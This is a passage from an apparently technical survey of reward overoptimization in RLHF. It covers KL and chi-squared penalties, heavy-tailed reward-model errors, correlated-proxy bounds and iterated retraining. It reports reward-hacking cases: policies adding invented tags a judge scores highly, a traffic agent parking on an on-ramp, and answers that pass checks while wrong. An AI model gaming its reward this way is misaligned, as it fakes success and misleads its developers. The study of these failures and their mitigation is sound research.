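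Later evidence is more favourable. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes against learned rewards, tuned the penalty strength for each, and used the win rate to decide when to stop training early. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano, which had also supplied the preference data, preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

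| | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |

The unpenalized runs also stopped early, so they should have done as well if the penalty were only a form of early stopping. The table compares final win rates, not win rates at equal KL, so it doesn't show directly that the penalty improves the curve Gao and colleagues measured. The optimizers also differ, because Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch. This removes PPO's restraint towards a recent policy, so the explicit penalty may have supplied restraint that PPO normally provides.

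They also trained models on grade-school mathematics, where the penalty's benefit depended on how reliable the reward was. When a rule scored answers against the known solution, the penalty lowered the smallest model's test accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and barely changed the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. When a small language model judged the answers, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% without a penalty, but rose to 55.5% with one. Policies had learned to add brackets and invented tags that the judge scored highly. The larger model's figures appear to come from single runs, but a difference of more than 50 points is unlikely to be chance. Penalizing the size of the reward's gradient instead worked better than the KL penalty in all of these comparisons.

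### Extreme errors at almost no KL

In all of these examples, the policy has to move some distance before the learned reward becomes badly misleading, but Kwa and colleagues prove that this can happen when the policy has barely moved. Their theorems concern the tail of the errors, which is the probability P(X > t) that an error X exceeds a high threshold t. The tail is heavy if, for every a > 0, it exceeds e^(−at) once t is large enough.

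The construction is simple. Choose a threshold t and a constant c, and raise the probability of errors above t to c/t. Scale the probability of everything else down evenly. The average error rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of responses now has errors larger than t. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) × ln[1/P(X > t)]

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises. For an exponential tail, P(X > t) = e^(−t), the logarithm is t and the KL divergence stays near c. The table shows both cases for c = 10, with t⁻³ as the heavy tail. The average error rises by about 15 points in each heavy-tailed case and about 10 in each exponential one.

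| Threshold t | Probability above t | KL cost, heavy tail (nats) | KL cost, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

Increasing c can make the learned reward arbitrarily high while keeping the divergence arbitrarily small. This also holds for language models, because any reweighting of whole texts can be produced by some choice of token probabilities.

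Kwa and colleagues also prove that a policy with very small KL divergence from the reference can hardly raise the average of a light-tailed quantity. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy therefore has almost the same true reward as the reference or a lower one, however high its learned reward. They call a high learned reward with no gain in true reward catastrophic Goodhart. It can happen even if the errors in the learned reward aren't independent of the true reward.

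In the earlier formula, a heavy upper tail in the learned reward makes Z infinite, so no best policy exists for any β, and the result depends on how training proceeds. A fixed KL budget may be no safer. Kwa and colleagues argue that when the tail is heavy, rare, extreme errors yield far more learned reward per nat than better answers do, so the policy would probably use its KL budget on errors. Bounding the learned reward prevents this problem but can introduce another. For instance, a stock-trading system whose rewards are cut off at some level has no incentive to consider very large gains or losses.

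If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the penalty works much better. Write the learned reward as R + X, where R is the true reward and X the error. The weight exp((R + X)/β) is then exp(R/β) times exp(X/β), and by independence the second factor has no effect on the distribution of R. The average true reward is what it would be with a perfect reward model and the same β, although the policy also uses up KL on errors. It rises as β falls, and without limit if R has no upper bound. (The tails must be light enough for Z to be finite at each β, as normal tails are.)

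### Measured tails, and whether errors are independent

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, and found that they look light-tailed. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Only Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, and random tokens are a poor stand-in for a real reference policy.

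Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and this would raise the average learned reward by only about 0.026 points. Selecting high-scoring ordinary responses would raise it far more for the same KL. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse ones. A reward model with a limited input length has a maximum score, so its scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed. What matters in practice is how they behave over the range that a policy can reach.

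Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavier. They raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which preserved the ranking of responses. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the training reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, but the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Divergences that grow faster than KL gave steadier results. However, the 8th power also turns a score of 2 into 256, so β = 1 restrains the policy much less than it would with the original scores. Comparing results from the original and transformed scores therefore doesn't separate the effect of heavier tails from that of a weaker penalty. Zhang and colleagues also found heavier tails when they trained a policy specifically to exploit a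 reward model.

Overoptimization shouldn't occur when tails are light and errors are independent of the true reward, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on the true reward, though they acknowledge that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails. In some experiments, true reward fell below its starting level, which also suggests that errors depend on it, because independent errors can't cause such a fall.

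The penalty can fail even with normal tails if the error depends on the true reward. In the earlier example with a normal true reward of variance 1 and a normal error whose covariance with it is −1.5, a penalized policy changes the average true reward by (1 − 1.5)/β = −0.5/β. The policy is therefore worse than the reference for every finite β, and it gets worse as the penalty weakens.

Assuming that errors average zero at every level of true reward isn't enough either. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with variance 1, and the error has variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from responses in that middle range, so selecting for ever higher scores can't raise the average true reward beyond 1.

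### Where developers use the penalty in 2025 and 2026

The KL penalty remains standard with learned rewards, to guard against their errors. Developers are more divided about whether to use it with automatically checked rewards, where a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests.

*Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) presents the penalized objective as standard for checked rewards but sets β to zero, citing recent practice. Ackermann and colleagues report that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo language model teams dropped the penalty to let the policy move further from its starting point, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. They add that a penalty slows training and may not improve the result. Other papers still include the penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), which trains models to unlearn information, uses it to keep the model from moving too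 far from the frozen original, and *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses training with a fixed reference.

Some disappointing results may come from how developers calculate the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence can still produce a biased gradient, depending on how the training code uses it, and that such configurations can make training unstable or cause it to collapse. One estimate is the average of ln p(y) − ln q(y) over sampled responses. If the code differentiates this average while treating the samples as fixed, the gradient is the average of ∇ ln p(y), which is zero in expectation, so the penalty only adds noise. The paper also finds that a penalty can stabilize training on responses from a much older version of the policy.

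Dropping the penalty makes sense if the check is exact, because the learned and true rewards are then the same. A reward of 0 or 1 also has no heavy tail to exploit. But checks can accept wrong answers, for example when code passes the available tests but fails on other inputs.

Suppose the reference policy gives correct answers 20% of the time, wrong answers that pass the check 5% of the time, and answers that fail it the other 75%. The formula for p* multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. With β = 0.5, correct answers rise to 57% and wrong answers that pass rise to 14%, still a ratio of four to one. As β approaches zero, correct answers approach 80%. With no penalty, every policy that gives only accepted answers scores equally well on the check, including one whose answers are all wrong. We can infer from the formula that even a very weak penalty has some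 value when a check is imperfect.

Actual training may not reach that optimum, because updates that make one answer more likely also affect others. Moya and colleagues analyse unpenalized training and show that the share of errors among the answers the check accepts can grow as training proceeds. Correctness falls whenever this growth outweighs the gain from more frequent acceptance. In their language-model experiment, the check's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits of some responses reversed the decline.

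## Chi-squared penalties and guaranteed improvement

A policy can make extreme errors common at little cost in KL because KL averages only the logarithm of p(y)/q(y) over the policy's responses. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1:

χ²(p‖q) = Σ p(y)²/q(y) − 1 = Σ [p(y) − q(y)]²/q(y)

When a response becomes 1,000 times as likely, the ratio is 1,000 but its logarithm is only 6.9. In the toy problem, the chi-squared divergence is exp(x²) − 1, which is 1.7 at x = 1, 54 at x = 2 and 8,102 at x = 3. The KL divergences at the same values of x are 0.5, 2 and 4.5 nats.

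### From the reference policy's error to the new policy's

Chi-squared is useful here because it connects the reward model's error on reference responses to its error on a new policy's responses. Write e(y) = S(y) − R(y) for the error, ē for its average under the reference policy q, and σ for its standard deviation under q. Moving from q to p changes the average error by

E_p[e] − E_q[e] = Σ [p(y) − q(y)] [e(y) − ē]

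Subtracting ē changes nothing, because p − q sums to zero. Now divide the first factor by √q(y) and multiply the second by it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

E_p[e] − E_q[e] ≤ σ √χ²(p‖q)

The bound covers every policy at once, and σ depends only on reference responses, so a developer can estimate it before training starts.

In the three-response example, response C has an error of 3 and a reference probability of 0.01%, so σ is 0.03. A policy that always gives C has a chi-squared divergence of 9,999. The bound, σ√χ², is about 0.03 × 100 = 3, which is almost exactly how much the average error rises. If C were a hundred times rarer, σ would fall to 0.003, √χ² would rise to 1,000, and the bound would still be 3. The KL divergence would rise only from 9.2 to 13.8 nats.

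In the toy problem the bound is looser because it has to cover the worst error with the same standard deviation. It allows an extra error of 1.9 at x = 1 and 10.4 at x = 2, where the actual extra errors are 1 and 4.

### Why KL needs an assumption about tails

The corresponding inequality for KL holds for every positive t:

E_p[e] − ē ≤ (KL(p‖q) + ln E_q[exp(t(e − ē))]) / t

If the error is normally distributed, the right-hand side at the best t is σ√(2 KL). If the error has a heavy upper tail, the exponential average is infinite for every t, and the inequality gives no bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives similar bounds on the gain in reward. The gain grows at most as the square root of KL for tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and the bound is higher for somewhat heavier tails.

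The heavy-tailed policy from the previous section has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. The chi-squared bound requires nothing of the error's tail beyond finite variance.

KL determines how much learned reward a penalized policy gains. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves an exact formula for this gain. For the best policy under a penalty β, it equals β times the sum of KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p). But the formula doesn't separate the part of the gain that is true reward from the part that is error.

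### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns the chi-squared bound into a guarantee about true reward. It first defines a proxy as any reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. The first condition excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second is fairly lenient. In the toy problem, true reward falls from x = 1 onwards, but hacking by this definition starts only beyond x = 2.

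Their theorem bounds the gain over the reference policy:

(gain in R)/σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in S)/σ_S − √((1 − r²) χ²(p‖q))]

Here σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations of the true and learned rewards under the reference policy. To prove the result, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under that policy, then subtract r times the true reward from the learned one. The remainder has variance 1 − r², and the Cauchy–Schwarz step limits how much it can grow under the new policy.

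In the toy problem, the true reward has variance 6, the learned reward has variance 4, and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 4/√24, or about 0.82. The guaranteed gain for a policy with mean x is 3x − √(3(exp(x²) − 1)).

| Mean of the policy, x | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 0.87 | 1.1 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.73 | 1 |
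| 1.38 | 5.7 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 54 | −6.7 | 0 |

A developer who moved the mean to where the guarantee is highest would stop at x = 0.87 and get 98% of the available gain. The developer would not need to check the true reward after training starts, as they would with the KL penalty or the trust-region methods.

### Where the correlation comes from

The developer needs to know r, and can estimate a lower bound for it from, for example, the reward model's error on held-out data. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error under the reference policy is a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, r is at least 1 − ε. In the toy problem ε is one third, so r is at least 0.67. The guarantee of improvement is sensitive to r. If r were 0.6 instead of 0.82, the bound at x = 1 would be negative.

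The correlation can also be estimated from human judgements of reference responses, but a sample can miss the responses that matter most. In the three-response example, the exact correlation is 0.998, and the resulting penalty makes "always C" worse than "always A". A sample of 500 reference responses has a 95% chance of containing no C. If the sample contains no C, the measured correlation is 1, the penalty vanishes, and the policy learns to give C every time. I infer this weakness from the formula, and it seems to me the most serious one in practice.

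The lower bound may also be too weak to guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for every r below 1, there are problems where some policy improves both rewards but the lower bound never exceeds zero. In their counterexamples, part of the learned reward varies with the starting situation, which no policy can influence. For a language model, the starting situation is the prompt, and comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Subtracting each prompt's reference average from both rewards would remove this variation without changing any gain. If the rewards are still positively correlated, the bound then guarantees improvement for a small enough shift towards higher-scoring responses. This repair is also an inference.

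### Penalizing actions or visited states

For agents that act over many steps, the theorem's divergence compares occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty compares only the action probabilities within each state, and small changes in these probabilities can have large effects later. In Laidlaw and colleagues' blood-glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

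They prove that no penalty in a very broad family of penalties on action probabilities, which includes KL and chi-squared, can guarantee an improvement in every problem. In their counterexample, the reference policy has a tiny probability at each step of moving irreversibly into a bad state. Doubling that probability hardly changes the action distribution, but it raises the share of time spent in the bad state, within that part of the problem, from about half to about two thirds.

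The two kinds of penalty are the same when a language model gives one response to each prompt, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. They differ when a model uses tools or holds a conversation, because the replies it receives also determine which states it visits.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. In traffic control, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commuting time. The unpenalized policy parked a car on a motorway on-ramp, which let traffic on the main road speed past. In the pandemic environment, the proxy left out political costs, and in the glucose environment, it prioritized the cost of insulin. In a small grid world, a robot could stand in a sprinkler and see every tomato as watered. For the language model, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters and the "true"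 reward was one with 8 billion.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. For visited states, it shows the better of two versions, one of which ignores actions.

| | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, visited states | Chi-squared, visited states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
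| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Comparing visited states instead of actions helped more than replacing KL with chi-squared, especially in the glucose and pandemic simulations, where action penalties hardly improved on the reference policy or did worse than it. In the pandemic simulation, KL did better than chi-squared.

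For the language model, chi-squared's main advantage was that it was easier to tune. It beat the reference policy at five tested strengths spanning a factor of 100, while KL did so at two, about a factor of three apart. At each penalty's best strength, the median win rate against the reference policy was 52.8% with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL, but one of the five KL runs collapsed to 11.9%.

These comparisons used the true reward to choose the penalty strength, although the theorem was meant to avoid needing it. The language-model runs also penalized the chi-squared divergence, whereas the theorem uses its square root.

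### Chi-squared preference optimization

DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons, can use a similar penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) changes one line of DPO, replacing the response score β ln z, where z = p(y)/q(y), with β(z + ln z). The corresponding penalty is KL plus half the chi-squared divergence. If rewards span M points, the best policy under this penalty can make a response at most about 1 + M/β times as likely as before, compared with up to exp(M/β) times under KL alone.

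The following figures apply both penalties to the learned reward in the three-response example.

| β | KL: share of C | KL: average true reward | Mixed: share of C | Mixed: average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.54 | 0.02% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 0.89 | 0.07% | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 88% | −0.76 | 0.12% | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 100% | −1.00 | 1.0% | 0.98 |

With the best β for each, the mixed penalty reaches an average true reward of more than 0.99, while KL reaches 0.93, so a stronger KL penalty would not match it. The mixed penalty can keep response C rare while the policy moves almost entirely from B to A, because A was already common.

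Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the trained policy falls short of any policy p by at most a constant times √((1 + χ²(p‖q))/n), where n is the number of comparisons. The only divergence in this bound is p's, so poor data about other policies does not weaken it. The bound holds because the reward model's error can grow only as the square root of the chi-squared divergence, while the penalty grows in proportion to the divergence and eventually exceeds the error.

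The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the best penalized policy. The constant in its guarantee grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the paper gives no way to choose the ideal β from data. It also proves that no method can achieve this kind of guarantee for general preferences, which can be circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A).

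In their experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters learned to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline's.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method, win rate | DPO, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

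The difference between the two methods' best results is within measurement error. The chi-squared method mainly protected against a badly chosen β or too much training, though its results still declined after four passes at β = 0.05. The same β is also a stronger restraint in the chi-squared method, so the rows don't compare the methods under equal optimization pressure.

### The worst true reward with a given correlation

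Laidlaw and colleagues' bound isn't the tightest possible. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation r with the learned one and find the worst of them for each policy. Write g for the gain in learned reward divided by σ_S. The guaranteed gain becomes

(gain in R)/σ_R ≥ r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ²(p‖q) − g²)

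The new term, g², removes the part of the divergence that was needed to raise the learned reward. In the toy problem, the guarantee now peaks at 0.88 (near x = 0.8) instead of 0.77. But by algebra, the two bounds are positive for exactly the same policies, so the new one doesn't guarantee improvement over the reference for any additional policy. It changes only the size of the guarantee and which policy has the largest one.

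Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method in the same five environments, with competitive true rewards. They chose r by grid search, with values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. The search did not measure the real correlation, and the guarantee holds only if that correlation is at least r.

### What the guarantee costs

Chi-squared divergence is hard to estimate because rare responses dominate it. In the toy problem at x = 3, the average of p(y)/q(y) is 8,103, but half of the policy's responses have a ratio below 90. Half of the average comes from responses with y above 6, which the policy produces about once in 740 samples. A small sample will usually give a much lower figure and make the policy look safer than it is.

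For multi-step environments, Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio with a second network, trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. The network's outputs sometimes became so large that the researchers had to clip them and discard the most extreme 1% at each end when computing the divergence. This stabilizes training but removes the values that the bound depends on most. Liu and colleagues found that the network was also undertrained, and that policies still visited states that the reference policy never reached. Training the network for longer greatly reduced these visits.

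The penalty can also prevent much of the possible improvement when the reward model is good. Suppose the toy problem's true reward peaks at y = 10 instead of y = 1, with the same curvature. A fitted line then has a correlation of 0.998 with the true reward. Among policies that only move the mean, Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee is still highest near x = 2, where the policy gains 36 of the 100 points available.

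Best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. If scores are normally distributed, the theorem guarantees an improvement with n = 10 only if the correlation r exceeds 0.67. The threshold is 0.93 for n = 100 and 0.99 for n = 1,000.

Long responses make this much worse, because chi-squared divergence compounds across tokens while KL adds up. If each token independently has a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, a 1,000-token response has a chi-squared divergence of about 21,000, although its KL divergence is only about 5 nats. At 4,000 tokens, the chi-squared divergence is about 2 × 10¹⁷. Chi-squared is always at least exp(KL) − 1, so a policy 10 nats from the reference has a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000. Even with a correlation of 0.99, its learned reward would have to rise by 21 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

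## Retraining the reward model and moving the reference policy

KL and chi-squared penalties hold the policy near the responses that the reward model learned from. A trust-region method lets a design move much further because, after each accepted step, the centre of the region moves to the new design and the engineers rebuild the surrogate there with new values of the true objective. Developers of language models can do one without the other. Some collect new judgements but keep the old reference policy, while others move the reference policy without collecting new judgements.

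In the toy problem, refitting the line to the current policy's responses removes the gradient error. Suppose the policy has mean x, and the developer fits a new line to the true rewards of its responses, y = x + e, where e is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The true reward 2y − y² is then 2x − x² + (2 − 2x)e − e². Since e and e² are uncorrelated, the least-squares slope is 2 − 2x, which is also the slope of the average true reward. The two slopes are equal for any true reward, as long as the policy is normal with variance 1 and only its mean moves.

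### New judgements in every round

In iterated training, the latest policy generates responses, people compare them, and the developers retrain first the reward model and then the policy. The main reason for doing this, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is that the first reward model can become unreliable for high-scoring responses, which training moves the policy toward. That reward model learns from the initial policy's responses, most of which deserve low scores. The survey calls iterated training effective but expensive and time-consuming.

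Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning law, R(d) = d(α − β ln d), to predict how much retraining helps. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, in k equal rounds with a new reward model for each. They assume that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and all k rounds together gain

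d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

The first part is the gain from one long round, so retraining over k rounds adds βd ln k. Ten rounds add 2.3βd, and a hundred add 4.6βd. The extra gain doesn't depend on α, so if α reflects noise in the reward model, as Gao and colleagues suggest, retraining doesn't change the loss from that noise. The formula can't hold for every k, because the extra gain has no upper limit, and they expect their law to fail when rounds become very short.

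The toy problem satisfies the second assumption, since distances in one direction add up, but it violates the first. A round that starts at mean x has α = 2√2(1 − x), which falls from 2.83 at the reference policy to zero at the optimum. The total gain therefore never exceeds 1, regardless of the number of rounds. Real policies presumably also have less to gain as they improve.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated training over four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied preferences for 1,000 instructions per round. They varied three choices.

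| Choice in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | Newest only, all rounds pooled, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling was best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward function | Newest model, mean or minimum of all models' scores, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, mean and minimum came close to pooling |
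| Starting policy | The original, the latest, or a blend of parameters | The original was the most reliable |

Beyond about 200 nats, the gold scores of first-round policies became negative. By the fourth round, all three ways of combining the data kept the score positive there. The reward model that used only the newest comparisons had no more data than the first one, so its improvement must come at least partly from where the data lay. Pooling also made the dataset up to four times larger, which helps on its own. Gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every design.

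When each round started from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its mean gold score didn't exceed zero in the third or fourth. Gao and colleagues' formula describes this design, but the result doesn't refute the formula. It also predicts repeated losses if every round goes too far, and each round here ran for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. A trust-region algorithm would have rejected the first bad policy and tried a shorter step from the previous one. Going back to the original policy every round also removes the damage, but it discards whatever the policy had learned.

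Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, retrained much more often. Their policy had 9 billion parameters, and a larger reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated human choices. Their offline version collected all its choices on responses from the initial policy. A periodic version trained new models after every 25,600 choices, and an online version updated the existing models after every 64. The best version also estimated the reward model's uncertainty and used it to decide which pairs of responses to ask about. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched offline training on 200,000. They project that a million choices would match offline training on a billion, though this goes far beyond their data.

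Earlier online algorithms kept training their reward models on fresh choices among the policy's current responses, but the policy still improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for each response. They also penalized KL divergence from a reference policy whose parameters were a running average of the trained policy's, so the reference moved during training.

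*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for a version of this loop that fits each reward model to all comparisons so far, with a bonus for reward models under which some policy would score very well. When rewards are linear in known features, the total shortfall in true reward over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round falls roughly as 1/√T. This optimism makes sense only because new judgements can correct it. On a fixed dataset, the same bonus would favour responses that the reward model overrates.

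### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid the cost of new judgements by reusing old ones. Their comparisons come from the reference policy q, and they want a reward model that is accurate for the current policy p. They multiply each comparison's loss by

w = [p(chosen) × p(rejected)] / [q(chosen) × q(rejected)]

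and then retrain. People's preferences drop out of the formula, because a person would judge a given pair the same way whichever policy wrote it. With unlimited data, this procedure finds the reward model that best fits comparisons of the current policy's responses.

In the toy problem, weighting each reference response by p(y)/q(y), where p is the current policy and q is the reference, and refitting the line gives the slope 2 − 2x again, without any new truth checks. But as the policy moves away from the reference, a few responses receive most of the weight. By a standard approximation, n weighted responses are about as informative as n/(1 + χ²) unweighted ones, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of p from q. For n weighted pairs, the equivalent number is about n/(1 + χ²)². The table starts from 10,000 responses and 10,000 pairs.

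| Mean of the policy, x | Effective number of responses | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,700 | 1,350 |
| 2 | 180 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | fewer than 1 |

Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to the largest possible weight, so it too becomes useless when the policies differ greatly. Their method requires the reference policy to give positive probability to every response the current policy can write. Language models meet this condition in theory, but weighting cannot supply a comparison that nobody made, such as one involving the rare response C in the three-response example.

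The correction also matters only if the reward model can't fit both regions at once, as a straight line can't fit a curve. A large network may fit all the old comparisons however they are weighted. Its remaining errors would then come mostly from missing data, which reweighting can't supply.

In their language-model experiments, they compressed the range of the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, so a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely counts only 1.1 times as much. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and used a gold model with 8 billion parameters to measure how often the policy's answers beat reference answers.

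| Policy and task | Standard training | Three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs, but the improvement is consistent. It may have little to do with the reweighting, because the method also moves the reference policy of the KL penalty to the current policy at each stage. In a separate single-run comparison, standard training won 59.6% of the time, moving the reference policy while keeping the original reward model won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from moving the reference policy, as one would expect from weights so close to equal.

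### Learning from text without judgements

Domain adaptation uses new responses but no judgements of them. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model on labelled comparisons from one kind of text and unlabelled text of another kind. One part of the network learns to tell the two kinds apart, while the underlying language model learns internal representations that make them indistinguishable. A reward head learns from the labelled comparisons. If the reward depends only on what the two kinds of text share, it is more likely to work on the unlabelled kind.

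They bound the error on the new text by the error on the labelled text plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to be moved to match the other. K is the fastest rate at which the reward can change. In the toy problem K is 2 and the distance is x, so the bound rises by x. Their error measure can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once x reaches 1. A bound like this also requires true preferences to be much the same for both kinds of text, since we can't detect a change in preferences from unlabelled text.

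Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when transferring preferences from English to other languages, and from 84.5% to 92.0% with just ten labelled examples. Moving from short arguments to full student essays was harder. The rank correlation with human ratings reached 0.556, compared with 0.855 for a model trained on labelled essays. None of these tests involved optimizing a policy. In that setting, the new text would be the policy's own responses, and forcing them to look like ordinary ones might hide the features that make them bad.

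Human demonstrations can also serve as the fixed ground truth. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) takes its reward from a classifier that distinguishes human-written demonstrations from the policy's responses. With a frozen classifier, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. Retraining the classifier on recent responses suppressed this growth, because excessive length had become a way to identify the policy's responses. The method needs no new human work, but it rewards resemblance to the demonstrations, and those may be worse than what people would prefer.

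Other methods give the reward model no outside information. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds it the policy's internal activations, because retraining the whole model in every round takes too much computation. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model learns during training from the policy's responses and its own scores for them. Such updates may make better use of the information already in the reward model, but they cannot directly correct its errors. In the toy problem, a line refitted to its own scores at x = 1 still has a slope of 2, although the true slope is zero. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama also tested retraining the reward model on synthetic labels, which did worse than standard training in three of four settings.

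### Moving only the reference policy

A reference reset replaces the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy, usually after a fixed number of steps. Nobody collects new data, and the learned reward S stays the same. If training reaches the best penalized policy before each reset, every stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(S(y)/β) once more. After k stages,

p(y) ∝ q(y) exp(kS(y)/β)

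This is the optimal policy under a single penalty of strength β/k for departing from the original reference, as Ackermann and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper on gradient regularization. Enough resets therefore undo any penalty. In the toy problem with β = 4, each stage moves the mean by 0.5, so the policy overshoots the optimum from the third stage on. In the three-response example, ten stages with β = 1 produce the same policy as one stage with β = 0.1, which gives the bad response 88% of the time. A trust-region algorithm also moves its centre, but only after a check against the true objective confirms an improvement.

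Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, applied the idea to DPO and two related methods. They call the modified methods trust-region methods (TR-DPO and so on), although none includes a ratio test. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update moves the reference's parameters a fraction α of the way toward the policy's at every step.

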